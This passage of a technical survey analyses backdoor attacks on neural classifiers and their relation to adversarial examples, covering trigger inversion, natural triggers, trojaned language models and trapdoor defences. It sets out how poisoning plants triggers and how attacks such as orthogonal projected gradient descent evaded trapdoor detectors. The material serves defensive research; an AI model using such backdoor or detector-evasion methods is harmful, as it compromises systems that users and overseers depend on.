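To score orthogonality, they average the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over a batch of 1,024 clean images, do the same for triggered images, and measure the angle between the two averages. They count an angle of about 70° as orthogonal, which is lenient. Two random directions in a space with about 11 million dimensions, one for each weight in ResNet-18, would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90°. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, so the two gradients still overlap considerably in these networks.

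The table gives the angle at epoch 100 for a clean network and seven of the attacks, along with a linearity score.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | None | 42° | 0.47 |
| BadNets | Small patch | 79° | 0.99 |
| Blend | Picture blended into the whole image | 73° | 1.00 |
| SIG | Striped pattern | 72° | 0.77 |
| Input-Aware | A different pattern for each image | 71° | 0.99 |
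| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 65° | 0.82 |
| Reflection | Blended reflection | 61° | 0.88 |
| Composite | A combination of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 |

The composite attack has about the same angle as the clean network. Its trigger consists of features that the network also needs for ordinary images, so training adjusts the same weights for the backdoor and the clean task. Label-specific triggers, which change the label of only one victim class, have a similar effect because the network has to recognise the victim class as well as the trigger. With a patch as the trigger, restricting the attack to one class lowered the angle from 79° to between 47° and 50°, although the linearity score stayed at 0.95 or higher. The share of poisoned images hardly affected the patch's angle, which stayed between 78° and 80° whether 1%, 10% or 50% of the training set was poisoned.

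A backdoor can also work without orthogonality. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, the patch's angle was only 47°, but its success rate was still 100%.

They argue that defences based on pruning or retraining work best against attacks with large angles. The composite attack fits this claim, since Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a network to match the attention maps of a cleaner one, left its success rate at 94%. But NAD also left SIG at 96% and LIRA, a learned invisible trigger with an angle of 73° and a linearity score of 1.00, at 100%. It cut the success rate of WaNet, which scores lower than LIRA on both measures, to about 1%. The scores are therefore poor predictors of whether NAD will succeed.

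### What the linearity score measures

Zhang and colleagues use "linearity" to mean that a single hyperplane, a flat boundary, can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Their score instead measures how well a linear regression predicts each layer's output changes from its input changes. To compute it, they select the 3% of neurons in each layer that contribute most when the network processes triggered images. They then add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network and fit the regression to the resulting changes. The score is the regression's R², the share of the variation in the output changes that it explains.

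A high R² shows that the selected neurons respond to noise in a nearly linear way, but not that the triggered images all lie on one side of a flat surface. The selection also favours a high score, because a ReLU unit with a large positive input is on the straight part of its response, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for the linearity. Backdoor neurons still seem unusual, since highly active neurons in the clean network respond less linearly, with a score of 0.47.

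Zhang and colleagues describe a small group of neurons in a poisoned network when a trigger is present, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the scores of an ordinary network change almost linearly as the input moves away from an ordinary image. Either claim could be true without the other. A score of 0.99 for BadNets is therefore no evidence that the linear explanation covers backdoors, nor does a score of 0.47 for a clean network count against the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

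### The average shift that a trigger causes

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested more directly whether a trigger acts along one direction. They took images that a backdoored network classified correctly and recorded the 512 features that the network computes just before its final layer, with and without the trigger. The backdoor direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

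d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

They then added multiples of d directly to the features of 100 clean images in a ResNet-18 backdoored with a BadNets patch. They scaled each image's shift relative to the distance that the real trigger moved its features. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at 0.6 of that distance and close to 100% at the full distance. The average shift is therefore enough to produce the target label, without the part of the trigger's effect that varies from image to image. This is good evidence of a common direction in feature space, at least for a patch trigger.

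The experiment does not show that the direction belongs to the backdoor alone. The final layer of the network is linear, so the calculation for linear models applies to it exactly. Let w_t and w_y be the final layer's weights for the target label and the correct label, and let v be the shift in an image's features. The target's score then gains on the correct label's score by

(w_t − w_y)·v.

This gain must be positive whenever a change to the image moves its label from y to t. Every successful attack that turns y into t therefore has a positive component along w_t − w_y, whether it is a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example in a clean network.

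A useful control would shift a clean network's features for other images towards the average features of real images from the target class. This would probably also raise the target class's probability smoothly. Abad and colleagues did not report such a test, so it is unclear whether the patch produces features of its own or imitates those of the target class.

### Alternative triggers and a missing control

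If a backdoor is a direction in feature space, patterns other than the original trigger might activate it. Abad and colleagues searched for such patterns with a feature-guided attack, which uses PGD steps to maximise

−L(θ, x, t) + β φ(x)·d.

Here φ(x) is the vector of features, and β sets how heavily the search weights the backdoor direction d. The results are called alternative triggers. Unlike a BadNets patch, each one works on only one image and one network, so it is a targeted adversarial example found by a search that also gives weight to d.

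They ran this attack on CIFAR-10 networks that had been repaired either with NAD or with BAN, which fine-tunes a network while adding adversarial noise to its neurons.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
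| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

In their introduction, Abad and colleagues write that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, but none of these eight results is that high. They conclude that the repairs disconnect the original trigger while leaving a "backdoor region" in feature space that other patterns can still reach.

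That conclusion needs a comparison with targeted PGD on networks that never had a backdoor. For those networks, Abad and colleagues report only accuracy and the response to the original triggers. Untargeted PGD at 8/255 can reduce an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to zero. A targeted attack is harder, but a success rate of 74% to 87% on a repaired network could still be ordinary adversarial vulnerability. They also do not state which perturbation budget they used after the repairs. It is 32/255 in their main experiments and 8/255 in their appendix.

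Their other results do not settle the question. At 8/255, plain targeted PGD, without the feature term, worked on 98% of images for the unrepaired BadNets network, 97% for Blend and 99% for WaNet. The features it produced also lined up with d to a similar degree. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that different searches reach the same backdoor region. But they also found that moving along d raises the target's score far more than any other score, so an attack that raises the target's score will tend to move along d even if it doesn't use the backdoor.

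For Input-Aware, plain PGD at 8/255 worked on only 22% of images, so the kind of backdoor affects how easily an attacker can reach the target label. Either the other three backdoors made it easier or Input-Aware training made it harder. Determining which would require the result for a clean network.

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on alternative triggers with correct labels. For BadNets, Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10, those same triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time afterwards. A broad backdoor region would explain this, but ordinary adversarial examples would probably survive a few epochs of such training too. Abad and colleagues note that the strongest evidence would be a single alternative trigger that works across many images and models, and they leave this to future work.

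### Where untargeted attacks lead

An untargeted attack looks for any wrong label, so if a backdoor makes the target label easy to reach, the attack should often produce that label. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, using adversarial examples made from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A clean network spread these almost evenly over the wrong labels, but networks with a WaNet backdoor gave at least 40% of them the target label, whichever of the ten labels was the target. The same tendency appeared with other triggers, with traffic signs, and with backdoors that turn each label y into y + 1, where the attacks tended to produce y + 1. Their 2024 extension, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, reports the same pattern on ImageNet.

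Mu and colleagues then compared features just before the final layer. They measured the average distance between triggered images and two sets of adversarial examples, one made against a clean network and the other against the backdoored one.

| Backdoor | Examples made against the clean network | Examples made against the backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.9 | 78.2 |
| Blend | 124.2 | 75.1 |
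| Input-Aware | 40.4 | 28.7 |
| WaNet | 48.1 | 15.9 |

Mu and colleagues inferred that adversarial examples and triggers activate the same neurons. The distances support this only weakly. If many adversarial examples receive the target label, as triggered images do, and the final layer is linear, the features of the two groups must already be somewhat similar. In the paper's plot of the features, ordinary images of the target class also lie close to both groups, so the adversarial examples may have acquired features of that class. Switching off the neurons that respond to the trigger and repeating the attack would be a better test. Their theorem for linear classifiers also doesn't imply that the adversarial perturbation and the trigger are nearly the same, because the share of the perturbation's length that it guarantees along the trigger never exceeds 38%.

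Abad and colleagues found the opposite. In their backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target label was among those that untargeted PGD produced least often. The two studies' results differ most clearly for WaNet.

| | Mu and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples with the target label | At least 40% | 1.03% |
| Limit on the perturbation | Chosen separately for each backdoor; size and norm not stated in the main text | Max norm of 8/255 |
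| Network | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs |
| Clean accuracy | 94.2% | 78.9% |
| Success rate of the WaNet trigger | 99.5% | 60.3% |
| Target labels | Each of the ten in turn | Only class 0, aeroplanes |

Both groups poisoned 10% of the training images, so the poisoning rate cannot explain the difference. The strength of the backdoor might explain part of it, because a trigger that works on 60% of images affects the network less than one that works on 99.5%. But Abad and colleagues' BadNets trigger worked on 97% of images, and untargeted PGD still rarely produced the backdoor's target label.

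The perturbation budget is a more likely cause. Abad and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest decision boundary, and they think the backdoor region is not the nearest one for most images. With a larger budget, the attack can continue past that boundary and further lower the probability of the correct label, which may take it into the target's region. The norm could also matter, because a 2-norm limit lets an attack concentrate its changes where the network is most sensitive, while a small max-norm limit forces it to spread them over many pixels and prevents it from producing a bright patch.

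The ridge regression example also allows for both outcomes, because its best perturbation closely followed the trigger only when the weight along the trigger was large compared with the other weights.

The choice of class 0 may also have contributed. If adversarial examples were spread evenly across the labels, about 10% would receive each one, so 1.03% is far below chance. Class 0 is aeroplanes, which may lie far from most other classes in these networks, with or without a backdoor. Counting the labels the same attack produces on Abad and colleagues' clean networks would check this.

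Resolving the conflict would require attacking the same networks with several budgets and norms, and including clean networks for comparison. Mu and colleagues have shown that a backdoor can redirect untargeted attacks, but not that it usually does. A defender who attacks a suspect network and sees no preference for any label cannot conclude that the network is clean.

### Triggers on clean networks

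Abad and colleagues also applied their triggers to networks trained on clean data. The triggers produced the target label at about the chance rate: roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Adversarial perturbations often transfer much better, as the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did. This contrast comes from separate experiments, because Abad and colleagues did not measure whether adversarial examples transferred between their own networks. The universal perturbations also counted as successful if they produced any wrong label, which is easier than producing a specific one.

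The linear model can explain the difference. A test-time attacker fits the perturbation to the network's weights, which other networks partly share. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose almost any pattern as the trigger, and that pattern acts much like random noise on a clean network.

A planted trigger also works on other networks trained on the poisoned data. Backdoors and adversarial examples therefore both transfer through what networks learn from shared data, but the attacker adds the useful pattern in a backdoor attack, while adversarial examples rely on patterns already in ordinary images. This distinction is not absolute, because clean models already respond to the "inherent" triggers used against model merging, and searches of clean networks can find patterns that act like triggers.

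### How stable the target label is

Some descriptions of backdoors suggest that a triggered image should sit in an unstable spot. It still looks like its original class, so a little noise might restore the correct label. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested this by adding random Gaussian noise to an image 250 times and recording the predicted label each time. If p_k is the share of noisy copies that receive label k, their measure is the entropy

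W = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_c log p_c),

where c is the number of classes. W is 0 if every copy receives the same label. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if the labels split 90% to 10%, and 2.3 if they spread evenly over ten classes.

W was much lower around images with a working trigger than around clean images. A pattern that the network had not seen in training had no such effect. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between W and the trigger's success rate was −0.77, so the regions around more reliable triggers tended to be more stable. Grosse and colleagues call the lower W around working triggers backdoor smoothing. They had stopped training these networks at a clean accuracy of about 60%, which may have exaggerated the contrast by leaving many clean images close to a decision boundary. But networks with about 90% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures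 of clothing, also showed the effect.

The result fits a linear account well. If a trigger raises the target's score by far more than necessary, random noise will seldom undo the change. The linear explanation predicts the same stability for adversarial examples that lie well beyond the decision boundary.

Grosse and colleagues repeated the comparison with universal adversarial perturbations. They used a statistical test of how much W varies within a batch of images and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In separating working triggers from patterns the network had not been trained on, the test scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. In separating universal perturbations from clean images, it scored 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST. The 0.05 means that the difference was consistently reversed, with W varying more among the perturbed images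 than among the clean ones. Grosse and colleagues considered these results inconclusive.

The difference may come from how the perturbations were made. The algorithm for universal perturbations adds only the smallest changes needed, so many images probably end up just on the wrong side of a boundary, and not all with the same wrong label. Backdoor training pushes the network to give every triggered image the same label with high confidence.

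Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method, to find a small pattern for each class. Predictions were stable around images carrying these patterns, as they were with planted triggers, even when the patterns came from clean networks. Stability therefore accompanies patterns that push many images firmly into one class, whether they come from poisoned training data or from a later search. It does not prove that anyone planted a trigger.

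### Triggers without a fixed pattern

Some triggers, such as WaNet's, change the pixels by amounts that depend on the image, rather than adding a constant δ. WaNet moves parts of the image by small amounts, so each pixel in the warped image is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original. If warping makes a pixel brighter, the same warp makes that pixel darker by the same amount in the photographic negative. If warping an image raises a linear classifier's score for the target, warping the negative must therefore lower the score by the same amount. This means a linear score cannot respond to the warp in the same way on every image.

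A hidden layer removes this obstacle. If two ReLU units have opposite weights, one can respond when the warp brightens pixels and the other when it darkens them, and the sum of their outputs is positive in both cases. Pixel changes of opposite sign can therefore produce similar changes in the network's features.

Input-Aware triggers raise a similar problem, because a generator network produces a new pattern for every image. A linear model on pixels can detect these patterns only if they share a component. A deep network can learn to recognise a more abstract property that the patterns share and represent it along one direction.

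The measurements are compatible with this but do not establish it. Input-Aware has a linearity score of 0.99 and WaNet 0.82, but that score does not test for a common direction. Abad and colleagues calculated an average direction for all four of their backdoors, but an average exists however much the individual shifts differ. They tested whether moving along that direction was *enough* to produce the target label, but only for BadNets. The missing measurement is the angle between each image's shift and the average shift. It would be most informative in earlier layers, because any successful trigger has to move the final features towards the target label's weights.

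The composite attack uses a combination of ordinary features as its trigger. The trigger has no fixed pixel pattern, since those features can look different in every image, but a linear rule in feature space can still detect it. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the score of class A, feature B adds 1 to the score of class B, and each adds 0.6 to the target's score. An image with only A gets 1 for class A and 0.6 for the target, so the network labels it correctly. An image with both features gets 1 for each ordinary class and 1.2 for the target, so the network chooses the target. The backdoor then works through a linear final layer without any feature or direction of its own. This is consistent with the angle that Zhang and colleagues measured for the composite attack, which was almost the same as in a clean network. A defence that looks for a separate backdoor direction would have nothing to remove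 except features that the network needs to classify ordinary images.

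## Searching for triggers in poisoned and clean networks

A defender who downloads a trained network doesn't have its trigger and must find it before measuring how the network responds to it. The standard method, trigger inversion, searches for the trigger using only the network and some ordinary images. It is a universal adversarial attack with an unusual limit on size, so it can also succeed on networks that nobody has poisoned.

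### One patch for many images

The best-known method dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed searching for a separate trigger for every label. For a label t, the search looks for a mask m and a pattern p that solve

minimise L(θ, (1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ p, t) + λ · (sum of the entries of m),

with the loss averaged over the defender's clean images x. The first term is small when the stamped images receive label t. The second term keeps the mask small. The sum counts how many pixels the trigger replaces, and a half-replaced pixel counts as half. The search adjusts λ as it runs so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

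A targeted universal perturbation solves almost the same problem:

minimise L(θ, x + δ, t), subject to every entry of δ being at most ε in size.

Both searches keep the weights θ fixed and look for one change that works on many images, but they measure the size of that change differently. Suppose a universal perturbation changes every pixel of a uniformly mid-grey 32 × 32 image by 8/255. To make the same change, a mask with a black-and-white pattern needs an entry of about 0.063 at every pixel, and these entries add up to about 64. By this sum, a nearly invisible change to the whole image is as large as a fully visible 8 × 8 patch and four times as large as a 4 × 4 patch. By the max norm, it is smaller than either patch.

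Wang and colleagues expected a backdoor to show up as a small mask. If a planted trigger sends nearly every image to label t, then by definition the smallest mask for t is no larger than that trigger, provided that the search finds the minimum. Detection also depends on the other labels needing much larger masks, which only experiments can establish.

### The outlier test on ten labels

After running the search for every label, the defender looks for a mask that is unusually small. Suppose that a network with ten labels gives these mask sizes:

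14, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90, 98.

The median is 79. The distances from the median are 65, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 5, 7, 11 and 19, and the median of these distances is 8. This second number is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. It measures the ordinary spread and hardly reacts to one extreme value. The anomaly index of a mask of size s is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. For the mask of size 14, the index is 65 / 11.9, or about 5.5. The method flags any label whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median, so it flags this label. The next smallest mask, of size 62, has an index of 1.4, so the method does not flag its label.

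Replacing the 14 with 50 leaves the median and the MAD unchanged. The index is now 2.4, so the method still flags the label, although a 50-pixel mask could mean only that this class is easier to imitate than the others.

The test can also miss backdoors. If an attacker planted triggers for all ten labels and every mask shrank to a fifth of its size, the median and the MAD would shrink to a fifth as well, and every index would stay the same. This is because the test compares masks only with others in the same network and doesn't measure whether they are small in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are clean. According to a later paper from the same group, they acknowledge that the method fails when more than 36% of the labels have backdoors.

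### What the search recovered from poisoned networks

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and clean versions of them. In four of the backdoored networks, the trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. The other two came from an earlier attack whose triggers are designed to excite particular neurons. All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and all the clean ones had an index below 2.

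| Backdoored network | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly similar. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else, looked different and was 6 to 11 times smaller. It still worked on more than 97.5% of images and strongly activated the neurons that responded most to the planted trigger. So a search can correctly identify the target label and still return a pattern that the attacker never used. Wang and colleagues suggest that the triggers differ because the network may not have learned the exact trigger, and because the penalty on the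 mask removes any pixels that the backdoor does not need.

The test also flagged some labels that had no backdoor: one in the network with the neuron-targeting square, and 23 of the 1,283 in the YouTube Face network. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of those 1,283 labels would fall below the cut-off by chance. But the clean version of the YouTube Face network had no flagged labels, so chance may not fully explain the false alarms. Wang and colleagues did not consider them a serious problem, because a label with an unusually small mask is easy to attack whether or not anyone planted a trigger for it. This view is reasonable for a defender who wants to repair the network, but it doesn't help determine whether the supplier was honest.

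### Triggers that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for triggers in 56 downloaded models that had been trained in the ordinary way: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and 2 models that analyse program code. They looked for the kinds of trigger used in 20 published backdoor attacks, counting only those no larger than the planted originals. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the patch type, and the best existing scanner found 65.

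One of the patches covered about 22 × 22 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, or 0.9% of the image. It made a standard ImageNet network give the target label to 93.8% of 50,000 validation images. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison, in another ImageNet network, covered 4.6% of the image. An attacker could therefore find a smaller trigger in a clean network than the one planted in a poisoned network.

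The results for 20 CIFAR-10 networks varied with the kind of trigger.

| Kind of trigger | Average success rate | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | 88% | 76–96% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 86% | 61–100% |
| Stripes | 69% | 39–86% |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 32% | 19–46% |
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |

Each network's figure is the highest among the few target labels tried, so a typical label is probably harder to reach. The last row is little evidence of hidden weaknesses, because "aeroplane" is a reasonable answer when half the picture shows one. The low figures for warping are more informative, because WaNet's warping works well when an attacker trains a network to respond to it. Training can therefore create a response to a transformation that has little effect on clean networks.

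Tao and colleagues call the patterns they found "natural backdoors". They distinguish them from universal adversarial perturbations, which they say have no chosen target label, must be nearly invisible and act only on pixel values. The first two differences do not apply to adversarial patches, which are visible and can have a chosen target label. If a backdoor is something an attacker plants, a patch found in a clean network is a universal adversarial example with a visible trigger.

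The patterns also transfer between networks, as adversarial examples do. Tao and colleagues built four triggers, each designed to work on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, and tried them on five other networks with different designs. Most worked more than 70% of the time. Changing the optimiser, the batch size or other training settings usually weakened the triggers but did not remove them. They concluded that the main cause is the dataset, from which different networks learn the same superficial features. This agrees with the view that adversarial examples arise because networks rely on real but fragile patterns in ordinary images.

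It would also explain why backdoor repairs did not remove these triggers. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then briefly retrains the network, left the patches about as effective as before. A planted trigger may depend on neurons with little other use, but a natural one depends on features the network needs for its normal task.

### Adversarially trained ImageNet networks

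If natural triggers are a form of adversarial example, adversarial training should help against them. Tao and colleagues tested this on five ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, each with a different 2-norm budget. With small budgets, their search found patches within the size limit that worked more than 70% of the time. With a budget of 5, the smallest working patch exceeded the limit, but that network classified only 56.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

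The budgets help explain the weak effect. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a 22 × 22 patch changes each value by 0.5, the patch has a 2-norm of about 19. A budget of 5 allows the same change in only about 33 pixels, roughly a 6 × 6 patch. None of the networks had trained against a change as large as the patch, yet the largest budget still made some difference to patches.

Results were less regular for triggers that alter an image's overall style. The success rate fell to 20% in the network trained with a budget of 1 but was 60% in the one trained with a budget of 3. Adversarial training with a larger budget therefore did not reliably give more protection, though with only one network per budget, the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

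Training directly against patches worked better. When Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on triggers generated by their patch search, the success rate of new patches fell from 95% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell by two percentage points. This is adversarial training with a different size limit. It also had little effect on triggers far outside that limit, and half-image triggers still worked every time.

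### What a small working trigger proves

A small trigger proves that the network has a weakness, but not that anyone put it there. How much suspicion it should raise depends on how often clean networks also have small triggers. Suppose that 1% of the models in an online collection have backdoors, and that a scanner flags 95% of those and 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 95 with backdoors and 495 without, so only 16% of the flagged models would have one. Tao and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Ex-Ray*, in which natural triggers caused scanners to report many clean models as poisoned.

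Natural triggers can also hide planted ones. The outlier test flags a label whose mask is much smaller than the rest. If every label of a clean network already has a working patch of 500 pixels, a planted trigger of 2,000 pixels will not make its label stand out. The search would probably return a natural patch for that label too, because it is smaller than the planted trigger.

Testing a trigger on other networks can help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Planted triggers worked only at about the chance rate on the clean networks that Abad and colleagues tested, whereas most of the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues tried on new networks worked. A defender could therefore try a recovered pattern on several clean networks trained for the same task. If it works on them, that suggests a natural weakness, and if it fails, it is more likely to have been planted.

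This comparison is an inference from two separate studies. Tao and colleagues designed their transferable triggers against three networks at once, so a pattern found in one network may transfer less well. An attacker can also use poisoning to strengthen a weakness that clean networks share, as with the "inherent" triggers used against model merging. Such a trigger would transfer even though an attacker had planted it. Stronger evidence would have to come from the training data, or from comparing the network with one trained on data that the defender trusts.

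### Triggers made of words

Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. PICCOLO, one of the inversion methods that Tao and colleagues used, gets round this by filling each position in the trigger with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The weights are continuous, so the search can follow a gradient. It then pushes each mixture towards a single word.

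The 14 text classifiers all had natural triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80%. For one model that judges film reviews, inserting a single word changed the label 84.8% of the time. For three other models, four words were enough to succeed more than 94% of the time. Some of these results are less surprising than they seem. One trigger that turns a negative review into a positive one consists of words of praise, which a classifier of opinions should count as evidence, although this one gives them too much weight.

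These models choose among two to four labels. A model that generates text can produce far more outputs, so a defender may not know what behaviour to search for. Knowing the behaviour still doesn't identify the trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. If only one in a trillion of them made the model produce the planted output, the attacker's trigger would be one of about 300 billion sequences that work.

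The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, a competition on language models, gave entrants a model and the outputs that its planted triggers produced. It scored separately how often their inputs produced the right output and how many of the planted triggers they recovered. Entrants did much better at producing the outputs than at recovering the triggers. A defender may need only inputs that produce the bad outputs to retrain the model against them, but needs the planted triggers to recognise the attacker's messages or show that an attack took place.

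### Trapdoors that catch adversarial searches

If an adversarial search tends to find planted triggers, a defender can plant some as bait. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) trained networks with a faint pattern, called a trapdoor, for each label they wanted to protect. An attacker searching for a change that produces label t should then find the trapdoor for t.

The defender recognises such attacks by their features. Let φ(x) be the features of an input x just before the final layer, and let S be the average of φ(x) over many images that contain the trapdoor. The defence rejects an input when the cosine similarity between φ(x) and S exceeds a threshold. When every label had a trapdoor and the threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, the defence caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each of six standard attacks on four datasets. Accuracy on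 clean images fell by at most about one percentage point.

These results are good evidence that a planted weakness can redirect ordinary adversarial searches. They also bear on whether a backdoor has features of its own or only imitates the target class, which experiments with alternative triggers left open. When every label has a trapdoor, the defence compares an image classified as t with the trapdoor for t. If the trapdoor's features matched those of real images of t, the defence would reject most of those images too. The low rate of false alarms suggests that the two sets of features are distinguishable, at least for these faint patterns, which the defender chose for that purpose.

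The accompanying theorems show less than the experiments. They prove that an input succeeds as an attack if its features are close enough to the trapdoor's. The defence relies on the converse, that successful attacks have such features, which Shan and colleagues acknowledge they did not prove.

Neural Cleanse failed to detect any of the trapdoors in networks that had one for every label. The scaling argument predicts this, because no label stands out when all of them have triggers.

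### How attackers avoided the trapdoors

An attacker who knows about the defence can search for a change that produces the wrong label and also keeps the features away from S. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) began by combining the two aims in one weighted objective, but this caused difficulties because a search can use up its budget on one aim and fail at the other. Carlini's improved attack works on one aim at a time. At each step, it tries to change the label if the label is still correct, and otherwise tries to lower the similarity to S.

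The two steps often point in opposite directions, so each can undo the other. Let g be the gradient that makes the image more adversarial and h the gradient that makes it more detectable. Before taking a step along g, the attack removes the part that lies along h:

g − ((g·h) / ‖h‖²) h.

The result is at right angles to h, so a small step along it barely changes how detectable the image is.

With the original max norm limit of 8/255, this attack reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Chance is 0.5, so an AUC of 0.02 means that the clean image almost always scored higher. At a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones.

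Keeping S secret did not help. An attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images and average the resulting features. If the defence works as intended, those attacks converge on the trapdoor, so the average is a good estimate of S, which the attacker can use to avoid the defence.

Shan and colleagues reported these attacks in their final paper and tried two countermeasures. One was to use several trapdoors for each label, and the other was to have the detector compare only a changing random subset of neurons. On MNIST, using 5% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the attack that relies on knowing S from nearly 90% to 40%. They described this as preliminary.

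The random subsets did not protect the defence for long. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a CIFAR-10 version that they describe as including this randomisation. At a max norm limit of 0.01 and a false alarm rate of 5%, their attack produced the chosen wrong label without detection on 100% of images, compared with 2% in the original evaluation. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, the attack succeeded 93% of the time according to their table, although their text gives a figure above 99.9%.

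Trapdoors therefore change which weakness an ordinary search finds first, but they leave other weaknesses that equally small changes to the input can exploit. Shan and colleagues had concluded that trapdoors also destroy transfer, because at most 3% of the targeted adversarial examples they made on the original clean networks worked on the versions with trapdoors. But producing one particular wrong label on another network is difficult even without trapdoors, and they did not report how often the same examples worked on a second clean network. The later attacks, which searched the protected network directly, show that poor transfer did not mean that the network had few adversarial examples of its own.

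## What attacking or defending one way does to the other

In the trapdoor experiments, the defender planted a weakness in the network, which changed what an adversarial search found. In other experiments, researchers train a network to resist adversarial examples and then measure how easily poisoned data can backdoor it, or they use adversarial examples to repair a network that already has a backdoor. If the two attacks had the same cause, a defence against one should usually help against the other. Published results conflict on whether adversarial training makes a network harder or easier to backdoor.

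### Opposite results for adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training on PGD examples. They poisoned 5% of the training images by adding a small sticker to the bottom right corner (3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 21 × 21 on ImageNet). This was a clean-label attack, meaning they put the sticker only on images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. Such attacks are harder to spot than attacks with false labels but usually weaker, and adversarial training made this one much stronger.

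| Data | Training budget ε | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary / adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% / 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0% / 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 0.1% / 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The increase also appeared with weaker attacks. When Weng and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, backdoor success rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel sticker, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

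Manoj and Blum found the reverse in an experiment that accompanied their theorems on memorisation capacity. They also used MNIST and a training budget of 0.3, but they gave the poisoned images false labels, and their trigger was a faint X in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. After ordinary training, the trigger worked on 100% of images at every poison rate they tried, from 5% to 30%. After adversarial training, it worked on at most 6% of images for any target digit, and on at most 2% when the poison rate was 20% or lower.

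Judging by their training errors, the adversarially trained networks probably gave most of the poisoned digits their true labels. With 0 as the target label and poison rates of 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%, the networks disagreed with 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of the training labels, always slightly more than the share of false labels. Error on clean test digits was 2% without poison and 6% at the highest poison rate.

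Some of the contrast comes from the starting points, because a backdoor that works on only 17% of images has room to improve and one that already works on every image does not. But that doesn't explain why adversarial training almost eliminated one backdoor and strengthened the other. The two MNIST experiments shared a dataset, a budget and, in one setting, a poison rate. The most obvious remaining differences are the strength of the trigger and the labels on the poisoned images.

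### Faint triggers and bright patches in a linear model

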